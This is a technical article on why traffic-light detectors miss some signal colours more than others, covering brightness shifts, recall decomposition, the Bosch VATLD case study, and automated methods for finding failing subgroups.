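Even when a camera records every lamp accurately, a detector can miss more red lights than green ones because of its training images. The training set may contain too few lights of one colour, or too few of that colour at a particular brightness. The detector may also have learned to recognise a colour partly by what usually surrounds it. If the mix of lights changes between training and use, a small gap can grow much larger.

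### Few examples of a colour

A network learns by reducing its total error over all training examples. If only 1% of the lights are yellow, mistakes on yellow add little to the total, so training does little to correct them. Rarity also affects how the detector classifies an ambiguous lamp. Suppose an orange-looking lamp is equally typical of red and yellow lights, and the training set has 20 red lights for every yellow one. The chance that such a lamp is yellow is 1 in 21, so a detector that has learned its training data perfectly will report red. Red is the best answer as long as lights on the road have the same mix of colours, but reporting it lowers recall for yellow.

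In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues isolated the effect of rarity using handwritten digits. They coloured the digits red, green or blue and trained networks to identify both digit and colour, giving 30 classes. The 1,514 training images were very unequally divided among the classes, while the test set had 250 images of each. An ordinary network was 71.6% accurate. A network of about the same size that applied each of its learned filters in three hues was 91.4% accurate, with the largest gains on the rare classes. The ordinary network had evidently applied little of what it learned about a digit's shape in common colours to the same digit in rare ones. Giving rare classes more weight in training made no significant difference.

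Red, yellow and green lights also share a shape, so the same weakness could affect them, but there is less evidence from real signals. *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018) compared several networks on Bosch's images and found that all of them did poorly on yellow. It attributes this to the scarcity of yellow examples but does not test that explanation, and the high scores for yellow in LISA suggest that it does not hold generally.

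### Few examples of a colour at one brightness

A training set with equal numbers of red and green lights can still have too few very bright red ones. Suppose it has 5,000 lights of each colour, and 250 of each are very bright. Those 250 examples may be enough for green but not for red, because a clipped red lamp can look yellow, and what the detector learned from normal red lights then misleads it.

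A study of vehicle and pedestrian detection suggests that unfamiliar conditions can affect rare classes most. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images that contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses. They then tested the detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness without further training. Scores fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. Detection of buses worsened most, while detection of cars stayed comparatively stable. The scarcity of buses in the training data could explain this, but the test images contained only 23 buses in fog and 57 at night, so a few difficult buses could account for much of the result.

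### A colour learned together with its surroundings

A detector can use anything that tends to accompany a colour in the training images, including the lamp's position in the housing. Red lights often appear with a queue of cars and their glowing brake lights, so a detector trained on such scenes might be worse at detecting a red light at an empty junction.

Detectors rely on an object's surroundings more than one would expect from their usual scores. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted everyday objects from photographs into new natural scenes and ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false reports fell by 33% to 61%. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its AP on average, although it missed more than three times as many objects. For most missed objects, the detectors appear to have proposed no usable box, so a lower confidence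 threshold would recover few of them. Pasted objects can look artificial, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in unaltered photographs.

In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the orientation of the housing, a cue specific to traffic lights. They turned upright signals in LISA and BSTLD images on their side, with red on the left. The mAP of four detectors fell by 63.9% on average, the largest drop among 12 changes that also included fog and motion blur. Adding rotated lights to the training images roughly tripled the average mAP on rotated LISA lights, so the lights were still recognisable but the original detectors had not learned them. Lu and colleagues report only mAP50-95, which does not show how often a detector mistook one colour for another.

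### How an equal shift widens the gap

The effect of a changed brightness mix follows from a short formula. Divide the lights into brightness bins b, such as normal and bright. Let p(b | c) be the share of lights of colour c that fall in bin b, and r(c, b) the detector's recall for them. The recall for the colour is then

recall(c) = Σ p(b | c) × r(c, b)

where Σ means the sum over all bins. Suppose a detector finds 80% of normal red lights, 40% of bright red, 85% of normal green and 80% of bright green. The table shows what happens when the bright share of both colours rises from 5% to 30%.

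| | 5% bright | 30% bright |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.78 | 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.68 |
| Green | 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.85 | 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.835 |
| Gap | 0.07 | 0.155 |

The gap has more than doubled, although the detector has not changed and the shift was the same for both colours. If s is the bright share, the gap is 0.05 + 0.35s, where 0.35 is the difference between how much brightness lowers recall for red (0.40) and for green (0.05). If brightness lowered recall equally for both colours, the gap would stay at 5 points whatever the bright share. With equal numbers of red and green lights, recall over both colours would drop only from 0.81 to 0.76, understating the 10-point loss for red.

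A change in the mix of lamps can also make the detector's learned answer wrong. Suppose 250 overexposed red lamps and 500 yellow lamps look the same shade of orange in the training images. Yellow is then the better answer for such a lamp, because it is right two times in three. If the test images contain 1,500 of these red lamps and 500 of the yellow ones, yellow is right only one time in four. This is more than a covariate shift, because the better answer for the same image has changed from yellow to red.

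The calculation in the table assumes that recall at each brightness stays the same in the new place. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide a change in performance into two parts that allow a check of this assumption. Applied to the recall of one colour, their formula becomes

change = Σ [p_new(b | c) − p_old(b | c)] × r_old(c, b) + Σ p_new(b | c) × [r_new(c, b) − r_old(c, b)]

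If red recall in the new place were 0.60 instead of 0.68, the total fall would be 18 points. The changed brightness mix would account for 10 of them. The other 8 would come from lower recall at equal brightness, perhaps because the lamps are farther away or the camera is different.

### Splitting a gap between two colours

The same arithmetic can split a gap between red and green into two parts. Suppose 30% of the red lights in a test set are bright but only 10% of the green ones. With the earlier recall figures, recall is 0.68 for red and 0.845 for green, a gap of 16.5 points. To find how much of the gap comes from the different shares of bright lights, the evaluator recalculates it with the same share for both colours, a method called standardisation. The gap that remains comes from different recall at equal brightness.

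| Mix given to both colours | Gap that remains (different recall) | Gap that disappears (different mix) |
|---|---|---|
| Red's mix, 30% bright | 0.155 | 0.010 |
| Green's mix, 10% bright | 0.085 | 0.080 |

If the detector has lower recall for one colour than another at the same brightness, it needs better training on the weak combination, here bright red, or a camera that keeps red and yellow distinct. If the gap arises because red lamps come out too bright more often, changing the exposure to make this rarer may help, as may improving recall for bright lights of every colour. In this example, raising the recall for bright red from 0.40 to 0.80 would close 12 points of the gap, and cutting the share of bright red lights to 10% would close 8. Doing both would still close only 12, because brightness no longer matters once the detector finds bright red lights as reliably as normal ones.

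The share of the gap that comes from the different brightness mixes depends heavily on which colour's mix the evaluator applies to both. It is 6% in the row with red's mix and 48% in the row with green's, and both calculations are correct. The first figure is small because green detection would barely suffer if green lights were bright as often as red ones. The second is large because red detection would improve a great deal if red lights were bright as seldom as green ones.

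The choice of mix can even determine whether standardising widens or narrows the gap. If bright green lights were slightly easier to find than normal ones, with a recall of 0.90, standardising to red's mix would widen the gap by 1 point, while standardising to green's mix would still narrow it by 8. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in the death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care patients. The choice of reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, but larger and more flexible models don't remove the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both versions, since averaging them can hide a disagreement.

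This split is a form of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Economists have long used it to study differences in income and health between groups (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024). The original version assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the measured properties (*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, 2025). Brightness bins avoid that assumption because each bin has its own recall.

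### When brightness explains a gap

Pfohl and colleagues, in their work on disaggregated evaluations, say that a variable explains a gap if the model's scores and the right answers follow the same pattern in every group once that variable is fixed. Brightness therefore fully explains a gap in recall between signal colours only if the detector finds red and green equally often at each brightness. In the example, it finds green more often in both brightness bins, so brightness cannot be the whole explanation.

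Controlling for the full input explains a gap between groups if they differ only in how common each kind of input is, and controlling for the label explains it if they differ only in how common each label is. Both rules require that the model does not use group membership as an input. Neither variable is generally enough if the same input can have different correct labels in different groups. On US census data, controlling for the inputs explained differences between racial and ethnic groups better for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

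Brightness is only one property of a picture, so it may fail to explain a gap that the whole picture would explain. But controlling for the whole picture doesn't help with signal colours, because a clear red lamp never looks like a green one, which leaves no matching pairs to compare. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs of two groups barely overlap, controlling for the input appears to explain any gap, whatever its cause.

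A detector can be at fault for a gap even when brightness explains it. For example, a detector might find 80% of normal lights and 40% of bright ones in every colour, on a road where red lights are bright more often. Brightness would explain the whole gap, but the detector would still be poor at bright lights, and more training might improve it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish such a poor fit from a difficulty that even the best possible model would have. Controlling for the detector's own confidence would be even worse, because confidence largely determines whether a light counts as found, so almost any gap in recall would disappear.

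### Empty bins and hidden causes

Some brightness bins may contain only one colour. If a test set has 40 very bright red lights and no very bright green ones, it cannot be used to measure how well the detector would find the green ones. The evaluator can compare the colours only over the range of brightness they share, and report how many lights fall outside it. The evaluator can also merge bins, but the red lights in a wide "bright" bin may be brighter than the green ones, and a difference in recall caused by brightness would then be attributed to colour.

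Brightness can also be a proxy for other factors, such as size. When Gou and colleagues examined the dark, ambiguous lights on which their detector was least robust, many were far away, in the shadow of a building or tree, or partly hidden. Low recall for dark lights may therefore be due to small size, in which case brighter images would not help much. Splitting the bins by size as well would help separate the two effects, but it would leave fewer lights in each bin.

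Selecting lights by brightness can create a correlation that does not exist in the full test set. A distant lamp that looks bright in the image probably had a long exposure, so distance and exposure are correlated among bright lights. An evaluator could then blame distance for errors that overexposure caused. Singh and colleagues describe this effect, called collider bias, as a source of false alarms in their own method, and reduce it by first removing variables that have no correlation with the model's errors.

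### Tests that separate the causes

To test the effect of brightness, an evaluator can change it while keeping each light's size, position and surroundings the same. The evaluator multiplies all values in the test images' raw files by several factors, clips and converts them as the camera would, and scores the detector on each colour at every brightness level. If the detector misses artificially brightened red lights as often as naturally bright ones, brightness is probably the cause. If it finds the artificially brightened ones, the naturally bright ones must share some other difficulty, such as glare at night.

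*TigAug* includes overexposure and underexposure among its 12 changes. These two and motion blur, its three camera effects, lowered mAP by 41.8% on average. Motion blur alone lowered it by 63.5%, so the two exposure changes lowered it by about 31% on average. Lu and colleagues do not report AP for each colour, so their results don't show whether detection drops more for red than for green. They also changed lightness in a colour model that keeps hue fixed, so a red lamp fades towards white without the yellow stage that clipping would produce.

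In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) scored subgroups of pedestrians, rather than signal colours, under controlled conditions. They used a driving simulator because the same person can't be found on a real street in both clear weather and fog. In the simulator, they could change the weather separately from a pedestrian's skin tone, gender and body size. Skin tone and body size affected detection, but the effect depended on how these groups were distributed in the scene.

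Swapping a light's colour in place tests whether red lights are harder to detect or just appear in harder scenes. *TigAug* describes a program that cuts out the signal, fills the hole, changes red to green or green to red, turns the signal upside down so that red stays on top, and blends it back into the image. The evaluator can then compare both colours at each site. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sites, the detector finds only the green version at 60 sites and only the red version at 20. The gap in detection rate due to colour is then 4 percentage points. If colour made no difference and the sites were independent, those 80 sites would split about evenly, with 31 to 49 favouring each colour in 95% of cases.

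Repeating the swap without turning the signal over puts green on top and shows whether the detector relies on hue or position. The editing can also cause errors. In *TigAug*, human reviewers judged between 32% and 56% of the images unnatural for each of seven changes, including the colour swap. As a control, the program should cut out the original signal and blend it back unchanged. Changing the hue does not recreate clipping, so the swap test works best for lamps of normal brightness.

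*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows why such a test needs a score for each class. After two colour channels were swapped in images that a classifier had recognised correctly, the classifier still recognised 8.3% of the school buses but none of the redbone dogs, a breed with a red coat. The correct label for these classes stays the same after the swap, whereas a traffic light also needs a new label.

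To test whether scarcity causes the gap, a developer can retrain the detector with the same number of lights of each colour in every brightness bin. This usually means discarding images, so the developer should compare it with a detector trained on the same total number of lights in the original mix, and train each version several times. If the gap closes, unequal counts caused it, but if it remains, the more likely causes are how the camera records the colours or a real overlap between them.

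Balancing the colours with repeated crops of the same lights would not rule out scarce training data as a cause of the gap. *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors* (2020) balanced the colours in a set of BSTLD and LISA images by cropping 909 yellow lights about 22 times each, with small random offsets. The resulting 19,889 crops match the other colours in number but add no new lamps, junctions or levels of brightness.

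Another way to test a suspected cause is to correct it and see whether detection improves. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, generated 5,453 aerial images with controlled scenes, seasons and weather, and scored vehicle detectors separately for each condition. The detectors repeatedly did worst in urban and industrial scenes, as they did on real images. They then added small sets of real images from the weak scene types, about 2,000 each, to training sets of 28,000 to 147,000. AP50 rose by up to 13%, and the targeted sets needed far fewer images than untargeted additions. Generated images of traffic lights could be used the same way if they reproduce the colours a camera records when a lamp is overexposed.

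## Finding and repairing a failing subgroup: bright red lights in the Bosch data

A test team can only test whether brightness causes a gap if it already suspects brightness, and it usually starts with a list of missed lights and no labels for glare, shadow or brightness. To help with this, Gou and colleagues at Bosch built VATLD in 2020, a program that groups similar-looking lights so that engineers can see which kinds a detector misses. They developed it over a year with four engineers who test automated-driving functions, and tried it on BSTLD.

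The engineers supplied the detector, an SSD built on MobileNet V1, a small network designed for speed. Its AP on the test images was 0.752 for green, 0.599 for red and 0.560 for yellow. Its overall score of 0.478 was good at the time, since the SSD on Bosch's results page reached 0.41, but newer detectors score much higher on red and green.

### Turning each light into 32 numbers

Two crops of the same lamp can differ in thousands of pixel values, so comparing lights pixel by pixel reveals little. Gou and colleagues used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. They cut 10,683 lights out of the training images and resized each crop to 64 by 64 pixels. The encoder reduces each crop's 12,288 colour values to 32 numbers.

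They chose a type of autoencoder called a β-VAE, which encourages each of the 32 numbers to vary independently of the others. One number may then follow colour and another darkness. Training minimises the sum

pixel error + 100 × |KL − C| + 4 × colour error + feature error

KL measures how much information the 32 numbers carry about the image. C sets the amount allowed and rises to 20 during training. The colour error is high if a separate network, trained to classify signal colours, misclassifies the rebuilt light. The feature error compares that network's inner-layer outputs for the original and rebuilt images. The last two terms keep the rebuilt lights realistic, because the decoder also has to produce new training examples later.

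Nobody tells the encoder what the 32 numbers, or dimensions, should mean. The engineers work this out by looking at the lights at either end of each dimension. The diagnosis then has five steps:

1. Run the detector on the training and test images and record its confidence for every light.
2. Encode every light and arrange the lights on a map, with similar ones close together and each area coloured by the detector's median confidence.
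3. Draw a loop around an area of low confidence.
4. Rank the 32 dimensions by how well each one separates the lights inside the loop from all the others.
5. For the top dimensions, compare the distribution of the test lights with that of the training lights.

The ranking uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If z is a light's value on one dimension and s records whether it lies inside the loop, then

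I(z; s) = Σ p(z, s) × log₂ [p(z, s) / (p(z) × p(s))]

Suppose the loop contains 10% of the lights. A dimension scores 0 bits if these lights are spread along it in the same way as the others. If they all fall in the upper half of a dimension, splitting it at the middle gives 0.11 bits. A dimension that separates them perfectly gives 0.47 bits, the most possible for a group of this size. A high rank means that the selected lights have something in common, but that may not be why the detector failed.

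### Bright red lights and dark lights

The map ran from green to red, and confidence was clearly lower on the red side. At the far red end was a group of lights that looked clear and bright to the engineers, who were surprised that the detector had trouble with them. The two top-ranked dimensions for this group, 7 and 13, both placed it at the very bright end. Lights this bright were much more common in the test images than in the training images.

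Gou and colleagues show this difference in a chart, without percentages, but their later repair indicates roughly how rare the lights were. They made 475 variants, five for every training light in the bright red range, so the range held about 95 lights. Behrendt, Novak and Botros, who introduced BSTLD in *A Deep Learning Approach to Traffic Lights*, count 4,164 red lights in the training images, including arrows, so only about 2% of the red training lights were this bright. The same calculation gives about 93 training examples for a group of low-confidence yellow lights that also stood out.

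The detector also did poorly on dark lights of unclear colour, although the training images contained plenty of them. It had low confidence even in the dark lights it had trained on. Distance and shadow, which leave little colour to detect, are a more plausible explanation than a shortage of examples. Without the comparison with the training images, an engineer might have treated the two groups as the same problem and collected thousands more images of dark lights for little benefit.

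The map also revealed labelling errors. Some confident detections with no matching ground-truth box were real traffic lights that the annotators had missed. Less confident unmatched detections included pedestrian signs and the rear lights of cars.

### Two kinds of repair

For the first repair, the engineers took the rare bright red and yellow training lights, varied the relevant dimensions within the range where the detector was weak, and used the decoder to generate 940 new lights (475 red and 465 yellow). They blended these into the original street scenes and continued training the detector on the old and new images together.

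The second repair used generated hard cases. A program starts with a training light that the detector finds and searches for a small change to the 32 numbers that makes the detector miss it. The program has no access to the detector's internals, so it tries 512 random variations, estimates which direction lowers the confidence, and moves that way for up to 500 steps. None of the 32 numbers may change by more than two standard deviations, which keeps the light plausible. After each step, the program pastes the redrawn light back into its scene and checks whether the confidence has dropped below 0.5. The search succeeded for 6,830 of 7,286 lights.

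Gou and colleagues trained on 3,401 of these hard cases, about half, and kept the rest for testing. In another version they added 1,242 more, made from dark, ambiguous lights. For these they fixed the dimensions for darkness and colour ambiguity, plus three others chosen at random, so that the search had to find other ways to make the detector fail.

The table shows AP on the real test images. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs.

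| Added lights | Red | Yellow | Green | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.560 | 0.752 | 0.478 |
| 940 bright red and yellow | 0.643 ± 0.009 | 0.582 ± 0.033 | 0.748 ± 0.013 | 0.493 ± 0.008 |
| 3,401 hard cases | 0.600 ± 0.015 | 0.682 ± 0.044 | 0.732 ± 0.005 | 0.504 ± 0.014 |
| 4,643 hard cases | 0.599 ± 0.017 | 0.758 ± 0.022 | 0.716 ± 0.023 | 0.518 ± 0.013 |

The 940 bright lights narrowed the gap between green and red from 0.153 to 0.105, almost entirely by improving red. The larger set of hard cases narrowed it to 0.117, but only because green got worse. Red did improve on the generated test cases, from 0.527 to 0.724, so the detector had learned to handle the kind of red light the search produced, but this was evidently not the kind it was missing on the street.

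### How far the scores support the diagnosis

The overall score is less informative about the three colours because it appears to include a fourth class, lights that are off, which the results table omits. The overall scores fit only if this class scored about zero before and after every repair, as it did with other detectors on BSTLD. For the original detector, (0.599 + 0.560 + 0.752 + 0) / 4 is 0.478. Over the three colours alone, the mean rose from 0.637 to 0.658 after repair with the bright lights and to 0.691 after repair with the larger set of hard cases.

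That last improvement is due to yellow, whose score is probably based on only two or three phases. Weighting each colour by its number of test boxes makes the version with the best overall score the worst of the four. The original detector then scores 0.687, the one with added bright lights 0.703, and the two with hard cases 0.678 and 0.669.

Gou and colleagues call the first repair's gains on both red and yellow significant. For yellow, the gain of 0.022 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.033 between runs, and the original detector is a single model, so its own variation between runs is unknown. For red, the gain of 0.044 is almost five times the spread between runs. Longer training probably doesn't explain the red gain, because the detectors with hard cases also trained for longer and did not improve on red. The team could have tested whether the generated variants were needed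 by repeating the 95 original bright red lights five times each and comparing the results.

A more serious weakness is that the engineers found the bright red lights by studying the test images, then scored the repair on those same images. No test image entered the training set, but the engineers chose what to add to suit one drive. That drive's 5,321 red boxes are equivalent to less than six minutes of a single lamp in view at 15.6 frames per second. If a handful of lamps supplied most of the very bright boxes, the gain in red may be limited to those lamps. Behrendt and colleagues recorded the training and test images on different roads and at different times, so a difference in sunlight or exposure between the drives could have caused the whole shift.

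Gou and colleagues also did not examine clipping. The conversion from the camera's red-clear-clear-blue filter can turn an overexposed red lamp yellow. If that happened here, the camera would be part of the cause. They could easily have counted the pixels in these lamps that had reached the maximum value, or listed the colours that the detector reported for the lamps. VATLD's analysis could not show the reported colours because it reduced the detector's output to one confidence score for "traffic light" against background. A bright red lamp confidently reported as yellow would therefore have appeared on the map as a success.

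The successful repair doesn't rule out clipping as a cause, because extra examples can help with clipped lamps too. The detector may learn to rely on the lamp's position in the housing. The study supports only the conclusion that this detector was weak on very bright red lights and that adding generated ones improved its red score on this drive.

### Searching for failing groups automatically

With VATLD, an engineer has to notice the weak area on the map. Later methods search automatically for failing subgroups, called error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for people to interpret. It recommends searching in separate validation data, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and so make few errors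 on it.

Some tools combine existing labels, such as weather and time of day, and list the combinations with the worst results. *SliceTeller* (Zhang, Piazentin Ono and colleagues, 2022) also estimates, before anyone retrains the model, how improving some combinations would affect others. Such an estimate would have been useful in the Bosch study, where the hard cases improved results for yellow lights but worsened them for green. But a search through labels cannot find bright red lights unless someone has measured brightness.

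*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Bosch and two US universities that shares some authors with VATLD, works without labels. For every missed object and false report, the program cuts out one picture of the object and another of a region twice its size. A pretrained network turns the two pictures into numbers, and a clustering method finds dense groups of similar errors. The program then adds correctly detected objects that lie close to each group so that it can roughly estimate the group's precision and recall. Language models then describe in a sentence or two what the errors have in common.

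In a test on everyday photographs, the program found 13 groups of errors for a car detector, including one with a precision of 0.12 in which the detector often mistook motorcycles for cars. Engineers can also search for a suspected weakness. A search for cars in snow returned a group with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. That group contained only five false detections, eight missed cars and an implied three correct detections, so it is only weak evidence that the detector struggles in snow.

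To repair a person detector, Yan and colleagues trained it for one more round on training images similar to each of eight groups of errors. The mAP rose from 0.754 to 0.788, while one more round on the original training images lowered it to 0.727. This comparison is stronger than the Bosch traffic-light study's because it separates the choice of images from the extra training. But like that study, it used the same validation images both to find the weak groups and to score the repair.

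The written explanations were sometimes wrong. The program attributed one group of errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the more likely cause was that they hid part of the animal. It also misjudged very small objects, even when the researchers gave it their size, so its explanations may also be unreliable for distant traffic lights.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reverses the order by starting with possible explanations. A language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model scores every object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition. The program keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent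 trend. The result for cars hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few of them.

To test the method, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error in more than 12,000 images. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of 21 kinds of segmentation error. Of the ten objects the method ranked highest for each kind of detection error, an average of 73% belonged to that kind, compared with 63% for the best competing method. The method proposed 102 groups, 74% of which matched a known kind of error, while the competing method proposed 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched.

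The test was easier than real use because it replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for all objects outside the known error groups. This removed the scattered errors that often produce false discoveries. The trend rule is also lenient, because it takes the steepest slope found in any window, and a window may contain as few as five objects.

An evaluator can apply the trend test to signal colours without a vision-language model, because a program can measure lamp brightness from the pixels more reliably than the model can judge it. If the share of missed red lights rises steadily with measured brightness and the share of missed green lights does not, bright red is a good candidate for closer study.

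### Comparing two colours or two places

Most of these methods compare a group with everything else. A group can have an average error rate and still contain a large gap between colours, if the detector does unusually well there on green and unusually badly on red. *VATLD*'s ranking of dimensions could miss such a group as well. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search directly for conditions under which two populations differ most. Their method, DiffSub, maximises

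G × E − λ × C

E is the difference in outcomes between the two populations inside the subgroup, and G is higher when the subgroup covers a fair share of both. C measures how much the outcome still depends on other recorded properties within the subgroup, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The program starts with soft limits for each property, adjusts them step by step to raise the total, and gradually sharpens them into a readable rule.

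In one example, Xu and Vreeken compared the errors of two programs that predict whether a person has a high income. Among people without a doctorate who had medium to high capital gains, the simpler program was wrong 20% of the time and the other 3%. For traffic lights, the two populations would be red and green lights, the outcome would be whether the detector found them, and the properties would include brightness, size and position in the image. The result might be a rule such as "brightness above 230 and width below 12 pixels".

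The penalty C helps here because bright red lights may also be smaller than bright green ones. But it can only account for measured properties, and both colours must occur under all the conditions compared. DiffSub finds one subgroup at a time, and Xu and Vreeken advise treating each one as a hypothesis that needs outside confirmation.

The Bosch case also compares two places, the road in the training images and the road in the test images. Singh and colleagues designed their method, SHIFT, for this kind of problem. It first tests whether any subgroup has lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy in the new place, and then which properties could explain the loss. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the tolerable loss, τ, beforehand.

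SHIFT splits the data in two. With the first part, it trains models to predict the error rate for an object with properties x in the old place, Z_old(x), and in the new one, Z_new(x). The suspected subgroup consists of all objects for which

Z_new(x) − Z_old(x) > τ

SHIFT uses the second part to test whether the average loss in this subgroup really exceeds τ. This test covers objects that became harder to detect although their recorded properties stayed the same. A separate test covers subgroups in which the mix of objects changed for the worse, as it did for red lights in the Bosch data. SHIFT continues only if one of these tests raises an alarm. It then checks whether a change in a few properties, such as brightness alone, is enough to explain the loss.

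In simulations with a known harmful change in one subgroup, SHIFT detected a change in the mix of inputs in 94% of trials, compared with 46% for the better of two older tests. It detected a change in the outcomes in 56% of trials, compared with 26%. Results from the second stage call for caution, because SHIFT lists a property as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out. With little data, it can rule out almost nothing, so it will list many properties.

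The right repair depends on the cause of the failure, as an example from two hospitals shows. A model that predicts which patients will return unexpectedly lost 6.1% of its accuracy when it moved to a second hospital, and 15.4% in one subgroup. SHIFT flagged the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers then discovered that the two hospitals' data systems extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the changed mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss. Retraining might have hidden the fault. Similarly, if the bright red lights in the Bosch data look the way they do because of how the camera images were converted, adding more of them to the training set would leave the fault in place.

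In another example, a model trained in Nebraska to predict public health insurance did worse in Louisiana. An update limited to the affected subgroup and demographic properties scored 74.8 on a scale where guessing gives 50, while ordinary retraining scored 73.0. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues built SHIFT mainly for tables of data, but its first stage also worked on online comments that another model had turned into 768 numbers each. The 32 numbers from VATLD's encoder, or a few measured properties of each lamp, would be a much easier input.

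### False discoveries and fresh data

Any search through enough subgroups will find some that look bad by chance. *FreaAI* (2021), an early method for tables of data, therefore reports a subgroup only if it has a minimum size and a low p-value, the probability that a random selection of the same size would do at least as badly. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 lights, including 10 of the 20 in one subgroup. A random selection of 20 would include 10 or more missed lights only 0.23% of the time. That is a low p-value, but the rival method in Apple's test proposed 3,666 subgroups, and if all of them were this size, eight or nine would do at least this badly by chance.

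A common correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m subgroups from smallest to largest, finds the last p-value no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts that subgroup and all before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted subgroups should then be false discoveries. A version of GH-ESD with a rank-correlation test remained stable under this correction. But no such correction helps if the p-values are wrong, as they will be if a program treats 20 video frames of one lamp as 20 separate lights.

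Some groups look bad because of how the method forms them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, grouped chest X-rays automatically to check a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded properties such as age, sex and image type. But the method used the model's predictions to form the groups. The worst group consisted mainly of images that the model had called positive, and the model correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients in it. Grouping images by prediction partly gathers the errors by design, much as grouping lights by low confidence would.

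Bissoto and colleagues could explain many groups by the direction of the X-ray or by the presence of tubes and pacemakers, but a few remained unexplained. Two groups with similar recorded properties differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points. An unexplained group may reflect something real that nobody recorded, or it may have arisen by chance, and we cannot tell which by looking at the same images again.

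To test a suspected subgroup on fresh data, an evaluator can search one part of the data, write down the subgroup's rule, and test only that rule on the rest. A smaller difference is then enough for significance, even though the test uses less data. Testing 3,666 subgroups on all the data with the strictest correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, requires a difference of about 4.35 standard errors. A single test on half the data requires only 1.96. Standard errors are 1.41 times as large with half the data, so this equals 2.77 on the original scale. An evaluator who also wants to score a repair needs a third part, having used the second to choose the repair.

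For traffic lights, each part should consist of whole intersections, but the Bosch test drive has too few intersections for this. It would be better to confirm the result on new drives on other roads. The evaluator would set the brightness limit for "very bright" beforehand, check the lamps for clipping, and compare recall for very bright red lights with recall for ordinary red lights and for equally bright green lights.

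## Collecting and reweighting training data

Once new drives have confirmed that a detector is weak on, say, very bright red lights, its developer can change the training data in five ways. The best is to record more such lights, because new drives include new lamps, junctions and weather. The next best is to search the team's unlabelled footage for them. After that come sampling the existing examples more often and giving them more weight in the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Many teams will try these two first because they take almost no work, but neither shows the network anything new, and the evidence that they help is mixed. Generating artificial lights comes last because somebody has to build the generator and check that its lights look like what the camera records.

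### Recording new drives

Polley and colleagues chose the images in ATLAS deliberately. They filmed at 20 images per second but labelled only two per second, because neighbouring frames are similar. They kept fewer of the images taken while the car stood still, but kept every image with a yellow or red-yellow light. Their detector had done badly in rain, which DTLD and LISA lack entirely, so they added 2,776 images of medium to heavy rain. They also selected images that their current model had got wrong, for example by missing a distant light or misreading an arrow. The final dataset has 33,044 images.

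At two images per second, a four-second yellow phase produces about 8 images, compared with 62 at the frame rate of the BSTLD test video, so the same labelling effort covers nearly eight times as many phases. The drawback of keeping images from a standing car is that many of the extra red-yellow images probably show a large lamp at close range, because red-yellow appears just before green, when the car is often waiting at the line.

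The table shows mAP50 for four detectors, trained on DTLD alone or on both datasets.

| Detector | DTLD test, trained on DTLD | DTLD test, trained on both | ATLAS test, trained on DTLD | ATLAS test, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| YOLOv9e | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv10x | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11x | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

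The new images helped a great deal on ATLAS but made little difference on DTLD. Fine-tuning on local drives had also helped a great deal in Karlsruhe. These overall scores do not show which colours gained. Some of the improvement probably comes from the straight-right arrows that DTLD lacks. The choice of test images may also exaggerate the gain. The new images were collected based on the mistakes of a model that was at first trained mostly on DTLD. If the test images were chosen in the same way, they are unusually hard for detectors trained on DTLD alone.

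### Searching existing footage

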